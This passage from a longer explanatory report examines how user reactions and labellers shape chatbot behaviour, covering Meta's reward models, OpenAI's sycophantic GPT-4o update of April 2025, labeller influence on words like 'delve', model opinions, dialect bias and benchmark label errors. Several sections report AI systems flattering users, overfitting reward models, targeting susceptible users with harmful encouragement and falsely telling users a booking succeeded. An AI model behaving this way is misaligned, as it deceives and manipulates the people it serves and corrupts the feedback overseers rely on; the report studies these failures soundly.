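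How often people react also depends on what they are doing. Romantic role-play and image requests, for example, had very different ratios of positive to negative labels. A model can use this as a shortcut, by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer. Suppose half of all messages are role-play and half are image requests, and 1 per cent of the role-play messages get a heart, compared with 0.1 per cent of the image requests. Given one message with a heart and one without, a model that recognises only the activity, and guesses when both messages involve the same activity, will pick the one with the heart 71 per cent of the time.

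This shortcut is useless in training, because the answers a chatbot chooses between all belong to the same conversation. It also makes reaction models look better than they are. Han and colleagues' heart model picked correctly 85 per cent of the time on the same kind of test, but some of that accuracy may reflect the subject or the user's mood. In a better test, ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts. The heart model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that version got from real users. The model had therefore learned something about the answers themselves, at least for chatbots that had not been trained to raise its scores.

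#### Meta's failed version 12

Nie and colleagues also describe a chatbot version that was trained too hard against a reward model. Before each release, they measured how often their reward models scored the new version's answers above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent according to the reward model built on user traffic, but only 43.7 per cent on internal traffic, which came from Meta's own testers and contractors.

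In a week-long live test, people used version 12 about as often as its predecessor (up 0.05 per cent), but the amount of use fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted the reward model built on user traffic, learning to write answers that scored well without being more engaging. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

The report does not say that version 12's reward included reactions. Meta's main reward models learned from labellers' comparisons, so this failure is evidence about overfitting in general. But Nie and colleagues cite it, along with the biases described above, as a reason for keeping reaction models out of direct reinforcement learning. Meta kept only the reaction models that predict a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, and used them to help rank candidate answers. Meta then trained the chatbot on the best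 candidates with supervised learning, which gives it fewer chances to exploit a reaction model's mistakes.

Some of a chatbot's habits have another source. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this rise to the chatbot imitating earlier turns of the conversation. Imitation may also help explain why Meta AI sometimes kept saying goodbye once it had started.

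### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it gave them a larger role. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed.

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to how ChatGPT remembers users, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests (live comparisons with the existing model) seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. Nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests did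 not measure.

OpenAI sided with the users' ratings and began the release on Thursday 24 April. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

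OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI says this "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

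Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the weights are 0.8 for the main reward and 0.2 for the thumbs reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, even though each reward still gives the same scores.

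The A/B tests were a poor check on this kind of training because they measured users' approval through thumbs ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on those measures whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' unease was more useful because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's description of how it should behave.

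A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

A reward based on users' reactions may also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users. They trained a small Llama model on the simulated users' approval in four situations: talking about personal problems, booking travel, deciding whether to do something harmful, and discussing politics.

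In the conversations about personal problems, some users wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them. Others approved of sound advice. When only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave it almost only to them.

Even a small group is enough, because a chatbot can learn to treat its members differently from other users. If 2 users in 100 want encouragement instead of sound advice, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98. If it can detect which users want encouragement, it can please all 100 by encouraging those 2 and still giving the rest sound advice. Hired labellers pose a smaller risk, because a model normally has no information about which labeller will judge an answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on labellers on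 average.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it had a side effect in the travel bookings, where the booking tool failed and users could not see that it had. The chatbot trained without this filter learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. Filtering largely stopped the lying, but the chatbot started talking people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

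Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the changes. When 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's, presumably because nothing in the test questions identified the user as susceptible.

The experiment shows that approval can teach a model to target people. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble and wrote the rules for when users approved. They also acknowledge that one of the four situations was unrealistic. The models are old and small by current standards, although the researchers got similar results with a 27-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a general tendency to please users and doesn't mention targeting.

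Warning people about flattery may not be enough to make their reactions reliable. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly logical user who suspects that a chatbot is sycophantic but doesn't know how much. The user quickly notices extreme sycophancy and stops trusting the chatbot, but can still grow more and more confident in a false belief when the sycophancy is less obvious. A person in that position would sincerely give a thumbs-up to the answers that misled them.

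#### Users who cannot see the result

Users can also approve of a failure because they don't know about it, as in the travel bookings. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this over a longer period, again with simulated users. Very small models worked by day and trained each night on conversations that had seemed to go well.

Users of an online shop knew whether they had got what they asked for, but the main problem was that their politeness could be mistaken for satisfaction. One shopper, for whom the model had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me". A second model that interpreted users' reactions gave this the highest score, so the shopping model trained on a failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of five runs collapsed after mistakes like this on the first night, and those models almost stopped buying anything.

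Kongsilp then built a stricter interpreter, which ignored any reaction that didn't clearly judge the result. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by models trained on the true outcomes. But by day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They were learning from only about two conversations a day, though Kongsilp leaves open whether that caused the drop.

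In a customer-service test, customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. The interpreter read their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the conversations it selected were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent. It also fell with training on true outcomes, to 13 per cent, so the misplaced thanks explain only part of the decline. The test had only three runs of each kind, and larger models may do better, although no interpreter can recover information that the user never had.

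### What users notice that other judges miss

Users also know things that hired labellers and AI judges, who usually see only the text, do not. Someone who runs a piece of code finds out whether it works, and only the person who asked a vague question knows what they meant. The case for user feedback is therefore stronger for written complaints, which can explain what went wrong, than for hearts and thumbs.

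*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used 1,000 complaints from real conversations with chatbots. A language model rewrote each faulty answer twice, once with access to the complaint and once without, and a stronger model judged whether each new answer fixed the problem.

| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
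|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The comparison somewhat favours the complaints, because the test was whether the new answer dealt with the user's complaint. The judge was also unreliable on these conversations, agreeing only weakly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24). Better evidence comes from a second test with 2,000 errors that the researchers planted, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The judge agreed well with human checkers there (a kappa of 0.81), and feedback explaining the error raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent. In a smaller test, just saying that something was wrong raised it to 89.7 per cent.

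AI judges often didn't prefer these improved answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the real conversations in which only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a judge which answer was better overall. It chose the corrected answer 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. These figures depend on the unreliable first judgment of what counted as fixed, but with the planted errors the judge still failed to choose the larger model's corrected answer 45 per cent of the time. If a company replaces its users' complaints with an AI judge's judgments, it may lose the corrections that its models can't make alone.

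#### Training on conversation logs

Training a model on improved answers doesn't guarantee a better model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took user complaints from two collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, and had GPT-4o mini write new answers with and without the complaints. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

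| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Many complaints also reflect one user's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They judged that only 47.9 per cent of the complaints they found should change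 the answer for everyone, and removed the rest. Doing the same might have improved Liu and colleagues' results.

The two papers also disagree about measurement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier work undervalued feedback because it relied on AI judges, and GPT-4 scored both benchmarks in the other paper. But they didn't train any models, so they can't show that a better judge would reverse the WildBench results.

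Praise is a riskier training label than a complaint. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users sometimes praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. Complaints were mostly about poor answers. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

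### How companies use reactions now

Public documents only partly describe how companies use chatbot users' reactions in training. Anthropic lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its sources of data, but data can be used in training without serving as a reward. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would change how it collects and uses feedback, but did not say it would stop training on these ratings. Meta's account is the most detailed and covers work up to September 2025.

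Besides ranking candidate answers, Meta used its users' conversations to find faults for labellers to correct. For example, its character chatbots often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model also favoured English. Meta gathered examples from user traffic, collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model, and retrained the chatbot. On difficult test cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

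## Traces of particular groups of labellers in models' language and judgments

Commentators have blamed labellers for ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve", for chatbots' political opinions, and for some models' apparent tendency to value people's lives differently depending on their nationality. All of these traits could have other sources, and companies rarely disclose who labels their data.

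### What would count as evidence

Suppose a chatbot writes "moreover" far more often than most people do, and the company that made it hired labellers in Kenya. Three findings would make a good case that the labellers were responsible:

1. Kenyan labellers choose answers containing "moreover" more often than other labellers do, when both groups have the same instructions.
2. The chatbot starts using the word more at the stage of training that uses their labels.
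3. A copy of the same model, trained in the same way on other people's labels, uses it less.

The third finding would be the most convincing, because only the labellers would differ between the models. Ali and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained models on the toxicity ratings of separate social groups, and the resulting models behaved differently. A group of labellers can therefore leave a trace in a model, at least in an experiment. Outsiders can't run the same test on a commercial model, because they can't retrain it with different labellers.

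The second finding proves little on its own, because preference training can change a model's tastes without any human labellers. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data, to choose a sauce. Its choice of ketchup fell from 72 per cent of the time before any training on instructions or preferences to 6 per cent after preference training, while its choice of pesto rose from 5 to 67 per cent. Other language models had decided which answers in its preference data were better.

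### The "delve" hypothesis

The word "delves" appeared about 0.2 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and 14 times per million by 2024, according to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024). The paper identifies 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had spread without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did.

In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation for models' frequent use of "delve". Companies often hire labellers in countries such as Nigeria, where people speak excellent English and wages are low. If "delve" is more common in formal Nigerian English, these labellers may have favoured answers that contained it. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory" in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*.

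Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of English samples from many countries, and found no sign that they were especially common in any one variety. But most of the samples contain only about a million words. A word that people use a few times per million words would barely appear, so the search is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Labellers' English may also resemble a chatbot's because both learned their style from formal written English, without one passing it to the other. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang points out that Kenyan schools teach supposed signs of AI writing, such as "furthermore" and neat groups of three.

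Models also overuse similar words in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20. Nigerian English usage does not directly explain this, although a model could transfer a pattern from English to other languages.

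### Llama before and after a labelling platform left Nigeria

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find Nigerian labellers' influence. On 7 March 2024, workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, a labelling platform run by Scale AI. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Meta used the platform, Nigerian workers could have helped to train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Chooi left out Llama 3, which Meta released only six weeks after the workers lost access.

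Chooi compared the models in four steps:

1. Take each model before and after post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Have all four versions respond to the same two sets of prompts.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring words, such as "it is", appears in the responses.
3. Measure how far these frequencies are from those in a sample of written Nigerian English, and from those in a sample of US English.
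4. Subtract the distance from Nigerian English from the distance from US English. If the result rises during post-training, the model has moved towards Nigerian English relative to US English.

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, it is

D = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

where Σ means adding up over all word pairs. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two texts have no word pairs in common.

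| | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before post-training | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 after | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 before post-training | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 after | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference was the same for both models at the start. It then rose by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and fell by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, so by this measure Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moved away from it. In absolute terms, post-training took both models further from both kinds of English, but Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian sample than from the American one.

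Among the word pairs that contributed most to Chooi's result, "it is" and "is not" were more common in Nigerian English and in the trained Llama 2, while "it's a" and "it's not" were more common in US English and in the trained Llama 3.1. This fits research describing formal English as a mark of education in Nigeria. Chooi argues that if post-training always made models more formal, Llama 3.1 would have avoided contractions too. But a survey at one Nigerian university found that 87 per cent of students used contractions in their writing, so young Nigerian labellers may not avoid them.

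The samples may differ in more than nationality, as Chooi acknowledges. Word pairs typical of the US sample include "I was" and "and then", which suggest storytelling, while those typical of the Nigerian sample include "such as" and "should be", which suggest reports and essays. A model that learned to write more like an essayist would therefore seem to move towards Nigerian English, regardless of who labelled its data.

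The link to Nigerian labellers is also an inference. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and notes that Meta later bought 49 per cent of the company, but there is no public record of who labelled the data for Llama 2. Workers in Kenya and Pakistan lost access on the same day, so their absence could explain the change. Meta may have used different example answers or asked for a less formal tone. Chooi suggests checking whether the models moved in the same way relative to Kenyan English but not to Philippine English, since labellers in the Philippines kept their access.

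The counts of "delve" are too small to draw conclusions from. In roughly 240,000 word pairs from each version, the number containing "delve" rose from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. Each use of the word normally appears in two pairs, so there were probably about half as many uses. If anything, the word was more common in Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian labellers.

### Whether labellers prefer the words that models overuse

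In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested people directly. They first compared the words a small Llama model used to continue 9,853 scientific abstracts, before and after its later training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4 to 125. Of the 814 words that became significantly more common, 813 were also more common than in the abstracts' real endings.

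They then had the trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed versions containing any of the 21 best-known "AI words", including "delve", because people might recognise those words. From the rest they made 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the words the model had come to favour and the other with few.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They excluded 46.8 per cent, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and preferred the version with more of the model's favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

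A split that far from even would be unlikely if every rating were an independent coin toss, but each person rated up to 20 pairs, so the ratings may not be independent. A regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs gives the same 52.4 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 55 per cent. The researchers report a very strong result from this regression, but they tested the preference against zero instead of 50 per cent.

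Participants chose the version with more favoured words 54.5 per cent of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6 per cent when it did. They may have associated that word with AI. In the researchers' earlier experiment, with 201 people in India, participants also disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence.

If the 52.4 per cent preference is real, optimisation could turn it into a much stronger tendency. But the experiment had no participants from the United States or Europe, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young labellers may prefer newer usage. Or people who skim unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. The experiment excluded the fastest participants, who may have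 been the most likely to do this.

Neither Chooi's study nor Juzek and Ward's shows that Nigerian labellers taught a model to write "delve". Chooi did not observe any labellers, and Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their participants' choices.

Newer models can also pick up such words from the web. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* analysed 490,000 English-language samples and found that words typical of AI had become more common since ChatGPT's release. A model trained on such text may overuse "delve" even if none of its labellers like the word.

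### InstructGPT's labellers and models' opinions

OpenAI has published more about its early labellers than about later ones. In its survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30 per cent of respondents were Filipino, though labellers were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues later received answers from 19 of about 40 contractors. The reported nationality percentages match four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Zimbabwe but not Nigeria. Three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about labellers for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

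In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' opinions with those of 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from public opinion surveys. Models not trained on human feedback answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered more like liberals, people with high incomes and well-educated people. The researchers noted that these groups resembled InstructGPT's labellers in some respects, such as education.

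The match is suggestive, but most of the labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were not American, so their views on US politics may differ from those of American graduates. They also had few chances to express such views, because only about 1 per cent of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment and about 8 per cent for an opinion.

OpenAI's researchers may have had as much influence as the labellers. They screened labellers by testing how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough minimum of 75 per cent. A political leaning in the labels could therefore come from the contractors, from the researchers who selected them, or from instructions such as not to demean particular groups. Ouyang and colleagues also mention the customers who wrote most of the prompts. Many of them got access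 through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so they were not typical of the public either.

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar comparison across countries and found that a language model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. American labellers could have caused this, but so could pretraining on mostly English text.

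More recent measurements also suggest that the political preferences of different companies' models have a shared source. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between 150 US policy proposals, two at a time, and compared their choices with those of politicians simulated by another language model. Models from different companies clustered closely, mostly on the left. If each company's labellers were the main influence, this similarity would require the labellers or their instructions to be similar too.

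Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including on questions outside the training set. Later training can therefore change opinions a model already has, so labellers could influence them too. But the assembly's members were simulated, and the researchers deliberately trained the model on their opinions, whereas most labellers compare answers to everyday requests.

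### Dialect and toxicity labels

The evidence is stronger for classifiers that detect offensive language, because researchers can examine the labels they learned from. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or offensive language. Labellers were more likely to mark tweets as offensive if they had features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these collections wrongly flagged such tweets more often, and were up to twice as likely to classify tweets by African Americans as offensive compared with tweets by other people.

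Sap and colleagues also found that crowd workers were less likely to label a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English or that its author was probably Black. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected missing context.

Unlike the studies of "delve", this work connects a pattern in the labels to the same pattern in a trained classifier. But the experiment varied what labellers knew about the tweets, not who they were. It is good evidence that labelling conditions can produce dialect bias, but it doesn't establish how much the labellers' own backgrounds contributed.

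The bias persists in general language models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models from nine organisations rate texts in African American and standard American English. Eighteen rated the African American versions more toxic, and all 19 rated them less professional and their writers less employable. The average gap was 0.09 points for toxicity and 0.77 for professional tone.

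The paper attributes these gaps to prejudice against the dialect in large-scale training data, because models from the United States, Europe and China all showed them. It did not separate the effect of pretraining text from that of human labels. Companies also use models like these to label data, so a developer who replaces human labellers with one of them may reproduce the bias that Sap and colleagues found.

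### Delphi's moral judgments

Researchers have also trained models directly on moral judgments. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million examples. Crowd workers supplied most of the judgments. Some of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

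Delphi gave short verdicts that depended on context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. Delphi had clearly learned a great deal from its labels. Crowd workers agreed with more than 90 per cent of its answers, far more than with those of GPT-3, which had not been trained on those labels.

This does not show the influence of one particular group, because nobody trained a second Delphi on different people's judgments. Reddit users also influenced which problems Delphi learned about, even where crowd workers made the judgments, because people post there about conflicts they find puzzling or entertaining.

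Some of Delphi's answers probably did not reflect what its labellers thought. Users of the public version found that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, a comparison few labellers would have endorsed. Delphi may have learned the association in pretraining, or applied patterns from other labels to a question that made no sense. An objectionable answer from a model is therefore poor evidence that the people who labelled its data agreed with it.

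### Unequal values for lives in different countries

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o never stated such a rate. The researchers calculated it from many simple choices:

1. They asked which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as saving some number of people from one country or another number from a second country. They asked in both orders, because models often favour the option in a particular position.
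2. They gave each outcome an average utility μ (mu), meaning how much the model seems to value it, and a variance σ² (sigma squared), which describes how inconsistent the choices are. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ (phi) converts the gap into a probability.
3. For each country, they fitted the formula U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants.
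4. They calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another.

The last two steps can turn a mild preference into a high exchange rate. If a is the same for two countries, the rate is exp(gap in b / a). In an invented example, a is 0.1, so the number of people saved has little effect on the model's preferences, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States. The exchange rate is then exp(2.3), or about ten Americans to one Japanese person. Yet if both variances are 0.5, the model would choose to save one Japanese person over one American only 59 per cent of the time. A high rate can therefore result from a model giving little weight to the number of people saved, rather than great weight to their nationality.

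#### Objections to the exchange rates

Critics argued that the models may not have understood the question as a choice about whom to save. Under the original wording, models choose which of two states of the world they prefer without being told that the people in the other option will die, so they could treat the options as two pieces of news.

One critic reran the experiment, stating explicitly that saving people from one country meant that people from the other would die. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives with the original wording, but 1.7 with the new wording. The rate between Nigerian and American lives fell from about 12 to 2. The order of the three countries did not change, so the preference remained, but its size depended heavily on the wording.

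The paper's first author replied that the original question was meant to compare states of the world, but agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this. He also said that the rates were much closer to equal when models could reason before answering. Neither version of the experiment shows what a model would do if lives depended on its decision.

#### Results from newer models

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025), the blogger Arctotherium repeated the experiment on models available that October and found no common ranking of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern, valuing Nigerians most and Americans and Europeans much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the highest-ranked nationality only 33 per cent more than the lowest. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Americans first.

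GPT-5 valued lives from all the countries almost equally, but it was asked about deaths instead of cures, so its result is not directly comparable with the others. The smaller GPT-5 Mini was asked the same question and valued lives very unequally, favouring Chinese and Pakistani ones. Arctotherium did not let the models reason first, to save money, and used the original style of question, so the exact rates are no more reliable than those for GPT-4o.

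#### Whether labellers' nationality is the cause

Nigeria came first in GPT-4o's ranking, followed by Pakistan and India. A popular explanation is that labellers from poorer countries taught the model to value their compatriots more. Companies do hire labellers in such countries, but OpenAI has not published who labelled GPT-4o's data, and nobody has shown that these labellers favour answers that value their compatriots' lives more. The explanation would also need to account for why GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, gave such different results.

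Mazeika and colleagues suggest pretraining data as the explanation instead. They found that more capable models had more similar preferences, even across companies, and these models had learned from much of the same text. Arctotherium's results for race fit this explanation better than the results for countries do. Most of the models, including Chinese and American ones, valued white lives less than others. Models could also have become more alike by training on one another's answers. The pretraining explanation is more plausible than the one about labellers' nationality, though both are hypotheses.

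### Pretraining text and written instructions

Tracing a model's moral judgments to a stage of training is hard even when all the data are public. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that appeared in its answers to moral questions. Most matches came from pretraining, although answers in languages other than English drew more on later stages.

Pretraining text is so much larger than the other data that many phrases would match it by chance. The matches were also concentrated in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions, so they show where it could have found its wording but little about why it chose one side. The reward models that Christian and colleagues compared are better evidence, because they kept different values acquired in pretraining despite learning from the same preference data.

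Example answers can leave traces too. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers and compared these with the most common answers from 105 other models. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the common answer 23 per cent of the time after pretraining and 54 per cent after supervised training on examples. Part of this rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

When the researchers asked the pretrained model to pick a word, it never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but it began to do so after the supervised training. The training examples included conversations with an invented tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. A preference that looks like some labeller's taste may therefore come from artificial data.

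Written instructions can make labellers from different countries give similar labels. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors not to assume that "football" meant American football or that "the president" meant the US president. An American contractor who followed this instruction would have left fewer signs of their nationality in the labels than one who relied on habit. OpenAI also asked contractors to mark answers that expressed a moral judgment.

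Companies can also weaken labellers' influence by overruling them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* considers this legitimate when the labellers' role is to extend the designers' judgment.

Some models learn their preferences from other models rather than directly from people. For Tülu 3, an open model, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the highest-rated answer to each prompt became the preferred one. If GPT-4o's labellers gave it a bias, Tülu 3 could have inherited that bias from people who never saw any of Tülu 3's training data.

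## Wrong answers in benchmarks

Labels also determine how a finished model scores in tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with stored answers, which developers use to compare models. A model gets a point for each answer that matches the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a model gets no point for answering correctly but gets one if it makes the same mistake as the labeller.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 60 of the stored answers are wrong. Model A answers every question correctly, so it matches only the 940 correct stored answers and scores 94.0 per cent. Model B answers 912 of those 940 questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark on 40 of the other 60. It scores 95.2 per cent and looks like the better model, although it answers at most 93.2 per cent of the questions correctly.

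The general formula is

score = (1 − w)a + wm

where w is the share of stored answers that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is the share of the wrong answers that it repeats. If no model repeats any of them, every score falls in the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if some models repeat more of the wrong answers than others. In the example, each wrong answer that B repeats makes up for one mistake on a sound question, so B would beat A with anything up to 39 such mistakes.

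A model may repeat a wrong answer because it shares the labeller's misconception, because its training data contain the same kind of labelling error, or because it saw the benchmark's answers during training.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Researchers had long studied errors in training labels but mostly treated test labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked that assumption in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a method called confident learning to find suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe how it works:

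1. Train a model on some of the items and have it predict the labels of the rest. Rotate the items until each has a prediction from a model that never saw its label, since a model could otherwise have memorised the mistakes.
2. For each category, take the items that carry its label and average the probability that the model gives to that category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. Look for items where the probability of a different category reaches that category's threshold. Count each one as, for example, "labelled dog, probably fox".
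4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. Flag that many items, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another category to the recorded one.

The thresholds vary by category because a model can be more confident about some categories than others. If the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes, a picture labelled "dog" counts as a probable fox when the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.65. A picture labelled "fox" does not count as a probable dog when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, because the model usually gives "dog" a much higher probability for pictures of dogs.

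Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. A leopard, for example, is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The method doesn't allow for unusual items, so in the audit it flagged a correctly labelled picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit.

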